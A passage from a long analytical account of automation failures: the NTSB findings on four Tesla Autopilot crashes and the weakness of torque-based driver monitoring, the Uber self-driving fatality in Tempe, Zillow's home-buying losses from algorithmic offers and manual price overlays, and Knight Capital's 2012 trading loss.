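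Tesla released Autopilot's steering function to owners in October 2015. Autopilot combined two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver had set, or slowed to keep a chosen gap behind a vehicle ahead. Autosteer found the lane markings and kept the car between them. Together they made a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road throughout.

The car sensed the road with a forward camera, a radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors. It was best at following vehicles in its own lane. If the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, the cruise control no longer had a vehicle to follow and accelerated towards its set speed. Automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, worked only if both the camera and the radar detected the same obstacle, which an unusual shape could delay or prevent. Tesla had not designed it to brake for traffic crossing the road, and none of the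 other manufacturers that US regulators asked had designed their systems to do so through the 2016 model year.

Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. These roads were the system's operational design domain, but the software did not enforce that limit, and Autopilot would run on almost any road where it could detect lane markings.

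The car monitored the driver by measuring torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a car with the 2016 software first showed a message asking the driver to hold the wheel. If the driver did not respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder one, and finally slowed to a stop in its lane. Above 45 mph, the message appeared after one to five minutes without torque. Below that speed, it appeared only on sharper curves. Nudging the wheel restarted the timer.

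Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver looking at a phone with one hand on the wheel passes the test, while one watching the road with both hands in their lap fails it. Even a hand on the wheel may not register if the touch is light. Several other makers, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, also relied on torque.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Between 2016 and 2019 it investigated four crashes of Teslas with Autopilot switched on, in which three of the drivers died.

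### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither the driver nor the car had braked, and the car had not identified the truck as an obstacle.

The road was straight and dry, with the sun behind the Tesla. After the Tesla came over a slight rise, the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. The Tesla driver had less time to see the truck turning because, according to a witness, the truck began its turn after the car came over the rise. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

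Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed seven messages about holding the wheel, six of which were followed by a chime. The matching numbers suggest that the driver touched the wheel when prompted and then let go. Investigators could not establish what the driver was doing instead. They found no sign that a phone or laptop was in use, but the phone and one of the laptops were too damaged to rule it out.

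The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance ruled out. The European Transport Safety Council's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the crash a collision "that should not have happened".

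The NTSB made seven new recommendations. It asked Tesla and five other makers of cars with Level 2 systems to limit those systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged. These two recommendations became central to the later cases. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles and can seek recalls, to develop a way to verify that makers had put the limits in place.

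NHTSA had already closed its own investigation in January 2017. It found no defect in Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no case in which either had failed to perform as designed. The two agencies largely agreed on the facts, but NHTSA had examined whether the systems worked as Tesla intended, while the NTSB looked at whether the car and driver together were safe.

### Culver City, California, 2018

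In September 2016 Tesla shortened some of the delays before a warning and made Autosteer lock drivers out after three warnings. The next crash happened in slow traffic, where the delays were still long. On 22 January 2018 a Model S was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph in the carpool lane of a Los Angeles freeway. A fire truck was parked diagonally across the lane ahead with its lights flashing.

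Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved right, around the fire truck. The Tesla's cruise control no longer had anything to follow, so the car accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. A collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact, and the car hit the fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt.

The driver survived. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and never saw the fire truck. He told a police officer that the radio had distracted him, but a witness in another lane thought he was looking down at a phone or other device. He also said he had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. If so, the sensor mostly missed it, detecting his hands for only 78 seconds of the 29 minutes Autopilot was on.

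This driver knew that he had to supervise the car. He had not read the manual, but a Tesla salesman had shown him how to use Autopilot, and he thought the name inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. But he also found the system reliable, and he did not look up when the vehicle ahead changed lanes. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance, to a design that permitted him to disengage from driving, and to his use of the system against Tesla's guidance.

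### Mountain View, California, 2018

Two months later, on 23 March 2018, Autopilot itself steered a Tesla Model X into danger as an Apple software engineer travelled south to work on US Highway 101. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's records.

The car was following another at about 65 mph. Then, 5.9 seconds before the crash, Autosteer steered it left, out of the lane and into the paved triangle that separates the highway from an exit. Two seconds later, the car was fully inside the triangle and no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75. It struck the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The car gave no warning, and neither it nor the driver braked. The driver died in hospital.

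The paint on one edge of the triangle had worn away. Tesla's engineers thought that Autosteer had briefly lost the lane or had picked up a stronger line on the far side. People could still see the markings easily, so an attentive driver could have caught the error. Records from 27 February and 19 March show that the car had steered left at what appears to be the same place, and that this driver had corrected it within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median "again this morning".

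In the laboratory, people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked it more, but still not enough. This driver knew what mistake the system made and where, but still failed to catch it. He was probably distracted by a strategy game, which was open on his phone at the time of the crash. The phone had been transferring data at a rate typical of online play, and he had played the same game at about that hour on every working day that week. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone in the final seconds before the crash.

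The driver was probably playing a game on this trip, yet the torque sensor registered his hands for about 66 percent of the time that Autopilot was on, compared with about 1 percent before the Williston crash and 4 percent before the Culver City crash. This is the best evidence against using torque to measure attention, because by that measure he was by far the most attentive of the three drivers.

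The NTSB concluded that the probable cause included both Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. It also found that ineffective monitoring had made it easier for him to become complacent. The road authorities shared responsibility for his death because the state had not replaced the energy-absorbing cushion in front of the barrier, which another crash had crushed 11 days earlier. He would most likely have survived with a working cushion.

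The NTSB's nine new recommendations covered much more than Tesla. The board asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, given that people could be expected to misuse it. It also called for performance standards for driver monitoring, and then a rule requiring all new Level 2 cars to meet them. It asked phone makers to lock distracting functions while a vehicle is moving, and asked Apple, which had no policy on the subject, to ban its staff from using phones while driving.

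### Delray Beach, Florida, 2019

The fourth crash closely resembled the first. Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a truck rolled past a stop sign and began to cross a highway in Delray Beach at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 going 69 mph in a 55 mph zone hit the trailer and passed underneath it, killing the Tesla's driver. As at Williston, neither the car nor the driver braked.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the driver in this crash switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before it. The sensor detected no torque on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, so he seems to have let go about two seconds after the car began to steer. The vigilance decrement takes minutes to develop, so it cannot explain his behavior. A habit of trust built up on earlier drives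 might, although his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot.

The evidence of inattention is weaker than in the other cases. A lack of torque on the steering wheel does not prove that a driver was looking away, and security video suggests that the truck started across the highway only about four seconds before the crash. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to act. It blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot. It listed two contributing causes: Tesla's failure to restrict where Autopilot could run and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such restrictions. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, so it was well outside the conditions that Tesla's manual described.

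### Warnings slower than crashes

The hands-off warnings could not have been expected to help in any of the four crashes, because the delay before a warning was far longer than the time the danger took to develop.

| Crash | Time from visible hazard to impact | Hands-off time before the first warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williston | Up to 10.4 seconds | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Culver City | 3 to 4 seconds | 10 minutes |
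| Mountain View | 5.9 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Delray Beach | About 4 seconds | About 25 seconds |

Tesla had greatly shortened the delay by 2019, but a car traveling at 69 mph still covered almost half a mile before the first message. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe complied. Even a 15-second warning would have been too slow in these cases, because NHTSA's investigators had found that drivers usually get less than three seconds to notice a developing crash and respond.

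A warning system like this can only work indirectly, by keeping drivers in the habit of watching the road so that they are already looking when something happens. To do that, it has to measure whether they are looking. Cadillac was already selling a car with a camera that tracked the driver's head, and Tesla began monitoring drivers with its cabin camera in 2021.

### Where Autopilot drivers look

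Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab put cameras in the cars of Tesla owners around Boston to record how they usually drove, which four crashes cannot show.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared drivers' glances just before and just after they switched Autopilot off on the highway, using 290 such disengagements. With Autopilot on, drivers took longer glances away from the road. They looked less often at things that matter for driving, such as mirrors, and more often down or towards the centre screen. Of those downward and centre glances, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds, a length that NHTSA's research associates with a higher risk of crashing. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road in between.

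The study covers moments when drivers were about to take over by choice, so they may have been more alert than in the middle of a long, quiet stretch. It therefore probably understates how much people look away.

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), an earlier paper from the same university, was more reassuring. Fridman and colleagues examined about 19,000 occasions on which Autopilot switched off or the driver took over. Owners used it for roughly a third of their miles and generally dealt with difficult situations in time, so the researchers concluded that these drivers had remained vigilant enough for the job. The two results are compatible because a driver can look away more and still catch the common errors, which happen often enough to keep people in practice. Hazards such as a fire truck across the lane are too rare to show up in a sample of this size.

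Drivers may also pay less attention as they get used to the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the AgeLab followed 20 volunteers for a month, half of them in a Volvo that centred itself in its lane. By the end, drivers using the Volvo's system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. Only ten people drove the Volvo, but the direction of the change fits the laboratory findings on complacency.

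### A paid supervisor in Tempe

The problem may not be limited to ordinary owners, because a trained operator also failed to prevent a fatal crash. Uber, the ride-hailing company, employed trained operators to supervise its self-driving test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

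According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

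Uber's system then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed that delay to prevent hard braking over false alarms. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, since the two might interfere. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

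The operator had been looking down at a personal phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to monitor the system and take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. A second operator might have noticed the phone and would have given the first less reason to look down, though pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment.

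The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It traced the contributing failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber, which did not assess its risks properly, oversee its operators or guard against complacency. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored operators in real time and let the emergency braking work.

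Training and pay did not prevent complacency in Tempe, just as professional experience had not prevented it among the airline pilots in Mosier's simulator. The crash also shows how an organisation can come to rely on a human check. Uber removed two automatic safeguards because it assumed a person would be watching, and at about the same time it reduced the crew from two people to one.

### Tesla's answer

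Tesla held that the driver was responsible and that it had made this plain. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. Before using Autosteer for the first time, an owner had to accept a notice about staying attentive, and a reminder to keep hands on the wheel appeared at every activation. When the NTSB asked about limits on where Autopilot could run, Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver paid attention.

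Much of this is true. Tesla did warn its drivers, and at least two of the four clearly understood. The Mountain View driver's wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. Two of the crashes began when truck drivers failed to yield, and people also play with their phones in cars without automation. Four crashes also can't show whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall. A federal review of 956 crashes and a long dispute over crash rates later took up that question.

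The record is strong evidence against relying on warnings as a safeguard. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla announced that the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive. The NTSB found that none came in the last 15 minutes before the crash, even though his hands had left the wheel repeatedly. The case page for the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists a letter of 12 April 2018 removing Tesla as a party to the investigation. The agency objected to Tesla releasing details during the investigation.

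Google's volunteers had signed a promise to pay attention and Uber's operator was paid to watch the road, yet their attention lapsed, so there was little reason to expect that a notice on a screen would work better. In a statement attached to the NTSB's Williston report, board member Christopher Hart wrote that few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" may suggest to the public that they need not pay attention. The first crash showed how people used the system, so the misuse in later crashes was foreseeable, and a maker can design against foreseeable misuse.

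Five of the six carmakers that received the Williston recommendations told the NTSB what they were doing about them. Tesla never formally replied, although it kept adjusting its warnings and improved its lane detection. In February 2020 the NTSB classed Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. Only NHTSA could have required Tesla to carry them out. It had told the NTSB that it did not plan to check whether carmakers restricted their systems to suitable roads, and that it would act if a pattern of defects emerged.

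## Zillow's home-buying business, 2018 to 2021

Zillow has published estimates of what American homes are worth since 2006. A computer model produces these "Zestimates", which cover more than 100 million homes. They drew people to Zillow's website, and the company earned its money by selling real estate agents advertising and introductions to customers. A poor estimate might annoy a homeowner, but it cost Zillow almost nothing. In April 2018, Zillow began buying homes at prices that started from the same model, so a poor estimate could now lose the company money.

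The new business, Zillow Offers, was a form of iBuying, in which a company makes a fast, largely algorithmic offer, buys the home directly from its owner, does light repairs and resells it. Opendoor had started iBuying in 2014 and Offerpad in 2015. Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as Zillow's chief executive in February 2019, called the competition a race to reach large scale. He wanted Zillow to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month and to reach $20 billion in revenue within five years. Zillow's total revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion.

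Evidence on how Zillow set its prices comes from the company, from reporters who interviewed mostly unnamed staff, and from investors who later sued. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) adds accounts from former employees but also quotes the press at length. Where the complaint and a newspaper agree, their accounts may come from the same people.

### How Zillow Offers made money

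Zillow planned to make little on resales. It charged sellers a fee similar to an agent's commission and hoped to sell mortgages and closing services to its customers. If an owner turned down its offer, Zillow could still earn money by referring the owner to an agent. According to the Wall Street Journal, which the complaint quotes, Zillow intended to make no more than 2 percent on a resale so that sellers would not feel its offers were too low. Executives told investors that they aimed to keep the average return on a home within 2 percent of zero while the business grew.

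This left little room for error. Suppose Zillow expects to resell a home for $400,000 after $10,000 of repairs. It offers $390,000 and charges the seller a 5 percent fee, or $19,500. If the home sells for $400,000, Zillow has only the fee to pay interest, taxes, insurance and selling costs. A sale at $380,000 would bring in $20,000 less than expected, which is more than the whole fee.

### How Zillow set a price

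An owner who liked their Zestimate could ask Zillow for an offer. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in the early days Zillow hired local real estate agents to price the home and compared their price with the algorithm's. A second team of property experts, at headquarters in Seattle, vetted the offers. The complaint gives a slightly different account, in which pricing experts adjusted a figure that had begun as the Zestimate. An agent who prices a home independently provides a better check, because automation bias can draw a reviewer towards a number already on the screen.

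Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. The result was a forecast of the resale price, which Zillow made its initial offer. If the owner wanted to continue, Zillow sent someone to inspect the home and list the repairs it needed:

final offer = forecast resale price − estimated repairs

The owner could then choose a closing date between seven and 90 days away. After closing, Zillow still had to repair the home and find a buyer. It had owned the median home it sold in March 2021 for about 50 days, so a forecast might have to stay accurate for two to five months.

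Even a home's current value was hard to estimate. Bloomberg Businessweek gives the Zestimate's median error in 2021 as 2 percent for homes already listed for sale and 6.9 percent for homes that were not. Homes whose owners asked Zillow for an offer would often have been in the second group, with no asking price for the model to use. On a $400,000 home, an error of 6.9 percent is $27,600, and half of the errors for unlisted homes were larger than 6.9 percent. The agents and experts could correct some of these errors before Zillow made an offer, but they took time and cost money.

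### Fewer people between the model and the offer

Under Barton, Zillow cut back the work of the local agents and the Seattle team to make offers faster, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Automating the process also reduced costs and helped Zillow buy more homes, which executives thought necessary to make iBuying profitable.

On 25 February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as an initial cash offer in some markets. By June this applied to about 900,000 homes in 23 markets. Investors who sued Zillow said the change eliminated the pricing expert's part in the process. Judge Thomas Zilly summarised their account in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), at a stage when he had to accept it as true. An inspector still visited each home to estimate repairs before the final offer, but a person may no longer have judged what the home was worth.

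Zillow presented the change as a sign of confidence in the model. The same day, Stan Humphries, its chief analytics officer, told Bloomberg Television that when owners refused an offer and sold the usual way, their homes sold for within 1 percent of Zillow's offer. This was weaker evidence than it sounded because it covered only homes Zillow had failed to buy, and Zillow's losses would come from offers that owners accepted.

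### Raising the offers

House prices rose so fast in early 2021 that Zillow's forecasts fell behind, so its offers were low and many owners declined them. Zillow earned more than it expected on the homes it did buy. Its average return on a home, before interest, was 6.7 percent in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5 percent in the first quarter of 2021, well above the 2 percent limit. But it bought only 1,856 homes in that first quarter, 67 more than in the quarter before. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told investors in May that this was "not quite at the pace we planned". According to the Wall Street Journal, a senior vice-president internally called the situation "code red".

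Zillow responded publicly on 15 June by announcing a new Zestimate based on a neural network, a type of machine-learning system, which it said would react more quickly to the market. Reporters later found that Zillow had also raised its offers by other means. One person familiar with the decision told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company "turned up the dials" in the second quarter.

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the complaint, reported that managers started a plan called Project Ketchup, which staff took as a pun on catching up with Opendoor. It also reported that the company's software automatically raised the prices its analysts had confirmed, including through a "gross pricing overlay" of up to 7 percent. A 7 percent increase on a $400,000 home would be $28,000, three and a half times the most Zillow meant to earn on the resale. The investors allege that offers rose by an average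 of 4 to 8 percent across all markets between about the start of June and August.

The Journal reported that some employees complained in meetings and in the company's chat channels that Zillow was paying too much, but managers mostly did not address their concerns or told them the model was working as intended. Complacency and automation bias do not describe this failure well, because the analysts had checked the prices and often disagreed with what Zillow went on to offer. They could not stop the software from raising their figures afterwards.

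Purchases doubled to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and rose to 9,680 in the third.

### A slowing market and a full warehouse

Zillow could not repair and resell homes nearly that fast. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter, fewer than one for every three it bought. The company hired 2,500 people in the first nine months of the year but still did not have enough staff or contractors.

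Zillow blamed shortages of labour and supplies, but the investors allege that it had made the labour shortage worse. Because Zillow deducted repairs from its final offer, it could offer owners more by planning fewer repairs and paying contractors less for each job. Contractors began to turn down the work, and a backlog had built up by July. The median time Zillow held a home rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Zillow paid interest, taxes and insurance for each extra week, and its lenders limited how many homes it could hold for more than six months.

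American home prices were still rising in the autumn of 2021, but more slowly than in the spring, and Zillow had raised its offers to match the spring's pace. Its competitor Redfin had started making more cautious offers in March.

In mid-October Zillow paused new offers until the end of the year. Soon afterwards analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, found that two-thirds of the Zillow homes they examined were on sale for less than Zillow had paid, at an average discount of 4.5 percent. On 1 November Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. Zillow announced the next day that it would close the business.

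The pause in October had limited effect because Zillow had already agreed to buy thousands more homes. It owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200, according to RISMedia (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal. Together these make up the roughly 18,000 homes that Zillow admitted overpaying for, according to a later court order. Zillow therefore expected large fourth-quarter losses on homes it did not yet own.

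### What the loss figures measure

Press reports of Zillow's loss range from $304 million to $881 million. Most of the figures are correct, but they cover different periods and costs.

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| $304 million | The write-down in the third quarter of 2021 |
| More than $380 million | The whole loss from Zillow Offers in that quarter, including the write-down |
| $240 million to $265 million | Further losses that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter |
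| $544 million to $569 million | The write-down plus the expected fourth-quarter losses |
| $881 million | The loss of Zillow's Homes segment, which included Zillow Offers, for the whole of 2021 |

The $304 million figure comes from Zillow Group (2021), the company's results release. A write-down lowers the recorded value of an asset to what the owner now expects to get for it. Zillow attributed this one to buying homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Adding the fourth-quarter estimate brings the total to between $544 million and $569 million, and newspapers rounded the lower figure to $540 million or $550 million. Both totals were forecasts because the fourth quarter was only a month old.

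The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported the third-quarter loss of more than $380 million, which also includes operating costs. The $881 million comes from Zillow's full-year results. It includes a year of operating and interest costs as well as the write-downs, so adding it to the $569 million would count the same losses twice.

The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought in the third quarter. If those homes cost around $400,000 each, as the planned sale to investors suggests, Zillow had overvalued them by nearly 8 percent, which is close to the size of the alleged price increases. The increases may have caused the loss, but the similar figures do not prove it, because a write-down also depends on selling costs and how quickly the owner needs to sell.

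The Homes segment's third-quarter revenue also fell short, at $1.2 billion against the $1.45 billion midpoint of Zillow's forecast range (Krechevsky, 2021, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*). Zillow attributed the shortfall mainly to limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell. It still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so the losses did not threaten its survival.

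Zillow said it would cut about 25 percent of its workforce. Michigan Public put the workforce at more than 6,400 employees, but the Inquirer's figure of roughly 8,000 at the end of September fits better with that year's hiring and with the 2,000 job losses other outlets reported.

### The investors' lawsuit

Zillow's share price fell 32 percent over two days in November 2021, and investors sued within weeks. They alleged that executives had misled them by crediting the surge in purchases to better models and strong demand from sellers, while concealing that the company was adding to the prices its models produced. Zillow denied fraud. Its lawyers argued that it had disclosed the risks of a new business, which then failed.

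In December 2022 Judge Zilly let most of the case go ahead, and in August 2024 he allowed the investors to sue as a class. A federal appeals court upheld the class ruling in September 2025. Its opinion, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition, records Zillow's argument that it had not revealed its "manual overlays" until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period the lawsuit covers. In arguing this, Zillow took for granted that it had used overlays, so their existence no longer seems to be in serious doubt, though their size and effect remain allegations.

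The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026. On 28 October Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' class action without admitting wrongdoing, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). Insurance would cover about $48 million, and Zillow Group (2026) recorded the remaining $165 million as a cost in its third-quarter results. The settlement needs a judge's approval. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, said it would ask for preliminary approval, after which class members can object or leave the settlement.

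Before the settlement, Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* listed a trial date in September 2027. If the judge approves the deal, there will be no trial and probably no court finding on why Zillow paid so much for homes.

### Why an accurate model can still overpay

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its pricing model is right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Economists call this adverse selection. Owners know things about their homes that are missing from the model's data, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, and they can ask an agent for a second opinion.

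Suppose that every home is worth $400,000, and that a third of the model's offers are 5 percent too low, a third are exactly right and a third are 5 percent too high. Owners know what their homes are worth and refuse lower offers.

| Model's error | Offer | Owner's response | Overpayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5% | $380,000 | Refuses | None |
| 0 | $400,000 | Accepts | $0 |
| +5% | $420,000 | Accepts | $20,000 |

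The average error across all offers is zero. Across the accepted offers it is

(0% + 5%) / 2 = 2.5%

so the company overpays by $10,000 per home. A check of the model against all homes would find no bias. If the model's errors were twice as large, the average overpayment would double to 5 percent, although the model would still be unbiased.

The company could protect itself by lowering its offers, but it would buy fewer homes. If it cut every offer by $20,000, owners would accept only the one that had been 5 percent too high, which would now be $400,000. The company would break even on price but buy half as many homes.

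Raising offers has the opposite effect. If the company adds $20,000 to each one, the offers become $400,000, $420,000 and $440,000, and every owner accepts. For every 300 offers, the company now buys 300 homes instead of 200, and its total overpayment triples from $2 million to $6 million.

In practice, many owners will accept a slightly low offer to avoid viewings, delays and uncertainty. If every owner in the example would give up 5 percent for a quick sale, they would accept all three original offers and the average overpayment would be zero. An iBuyer can therefore make money if the convenience is worth more to owners than the company loses through its pricing errors.

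The economists Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru reached a similar conclusion in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020), a study of iBuyers' purchases and sales that came out before Zillow's losses. An iBuyer has to move quickly to be useful to sellers, which leaves it less time to learn about each home and exposes it to adverse selection. The companies concentrated on homes that were easy to value and quick to resell, and the economists' model suggested that iBuying was profitable only for homes like these. A company trying to buy 5,000 homes a month would have trouble being so selective.

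### The same market, with different buyers

Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021, according to its results, which was more than Zillow bought, and it made a gross profit. Offerpad, a smaller company, reported a small net profit for the year. Both companies used algorithms to set prices and faced the same rising market and shortage of builders as Zillow. Neither housing conditions nor the use of an algorithm can therefore fully explain why Zillow did so badly that autumn.

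Opendoor's success ended in 2022, when mortgage rates more than doubled and housing demand fell. It lost $928 million in the third quarter, including a $573 million write-down on its homes. That total loss was larger than any of the quarterly losses that had led Zillow to quit. Offerpad lost money every year from 2022 to 2025. Redfin closed its home-buying business in November 2022, even though it had been more cautious than Zillow in 2021.

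Opendoor survived by buying far fewer homes. It bought 1,169 in the third quarter of 2025, less than a tenth of the number four years earlier. That September it appointed a new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, who set out to increase purchases and use AI for more of the work. By the start of 2026, the company had never made an annual profit.

This later history makes Barton's decision look better than it did at the time. He wrote to employees that Zillow Offers would have to be at least ten times larger to succeed, which would expose the company to billions of dollars in possible losses. At that size, the business would have had tens of thousands of homes to sell going into the 2022 downturn.

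### Weighing the explanations

Zillow's explanation was that it could not forecast home prices well enough. Barton said prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. GeekWire reported that he told investors he could have blamed the pandemic or the labour shortage, adjusted the models and carried on, but he thought this too risky. The forecasts had certainly been poor. They were too low in the spring, and by the autumn Zillow was paying too much for homes.

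But the two errors may have had different causes. The models produced the low forecasts. If the accounts of Project Ketchup are right, the high prices came partly from managers, who decided that the models' estimates were lagging the market and added several percent to offers everywhere. The increase was in effect a second forecast, made by hand and applied to thousands of homes, that prices would keep rising as they had in the spring.

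Zillow was also slow to find out whether the increase was too large. It could measure its return on a home only after selling it, and it had bought most of the homes it sold in the second quarter before the increases took full effect. The homes sold that quarter returned 5.8 percent, nearly three times the intended limit. An executive was still citing that figure at an investor conference in mid-September, when Zillow was buying more than 3,000 homes a month at the higher prices.

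York Baur, the head of a company that sells software to real estate brokerages, expressed the popular view that Zillow had trusted machines to do what people do better. Baur had a commercial interest in saying so, though removing human checks probably contributed to the failure. Local agents might have caught pricing errors on particular homes, which would have reduced adverse selection. It is less clear that they would have foreseen a nationwide slowdown. The analysts who remained objected to the prices with little effect, so adding reviewers without authority would have made little difference.

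Adverse selection cannot by itself explain a sudden loss, because owners were just as free to refuse Zillow's offers during the three quarters when it earned good returns. It probably became more costly in the summer, when prices were changing fast and were harder to estimate. An owner with bids from several iBuyers would take the highest, so once Redfin grew cautious and Zillow did not, Zillow would have bought more of the homes it had overvalued. No published comparison of accepted and refused offers shows how large this effect was.

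Renovation delays are a good explanation for the revenue shortfall but a weaker one for the write-down. The delays added holding costs and pushed sales into a slower season, when Zillow had to cut prices to sell quickly. But home prices in general were not falling, so late renovations alone should not have caused an 8 percent loss in October on homes bought at the market price in July. The backlog arose largely because Zillow bought so many homes at once.

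Pressure to grow best explains how these problems came together. It gave Zillow a reason to cut back vetting, treat high returns as a fault, and raise offers while a competitor was lowering its own. The evidence comes largely from unnamed employees and from investors seeking damages, but the purchase figures and Zillow's reference to overlays in court support this explanation. Poor forecasts gave managers a good reason to adjust prices. The managers seem to have adjusted them too far because they were behind on a target, and they had no quick way to learn they had overshot.

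Zillow's losses may also have turned out smaller than they looked in November. The company reported in February 2022 that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had expected.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Zillow's losses built up over months while people inside the company warned about them. By contrast, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's stock market regulator, reconstructed the episode in an October 2013 order.

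Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The new code reused a switch that had activated a trading function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the switch turned on the old function on the eighth server, while the other seven worked correctly.

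That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count and never retested the function, so the server went on sending orders. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff saw that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those as well. The crew of the Nord 262 had made the same kind of mistake when they shut down their working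 engine.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute, while Zillow's third-quarter write-down, spread over the quarter, comes to about $3.3 million a day. At Knight's speed, even an attentive, well-trained person had little chance of finding the fault in time. For this reason, Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that a fast failure needs an automatic response. The SEC found that Knight lacked controls to block orders once they passed a preset limit on the firm's financial exposure, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

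Zillow's executives had enough time to make a decision, and a fixed limit on the number of homes the company could own, or on how far managers could raise an offer above the analysts' price, would have forced them to make one during the summer. Zillow's actual limit applied to its average return, which turned negative only after the company had bought the homes.

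## The federal Autopilot investigation and the dispute over crash rates, 2016 to 2026

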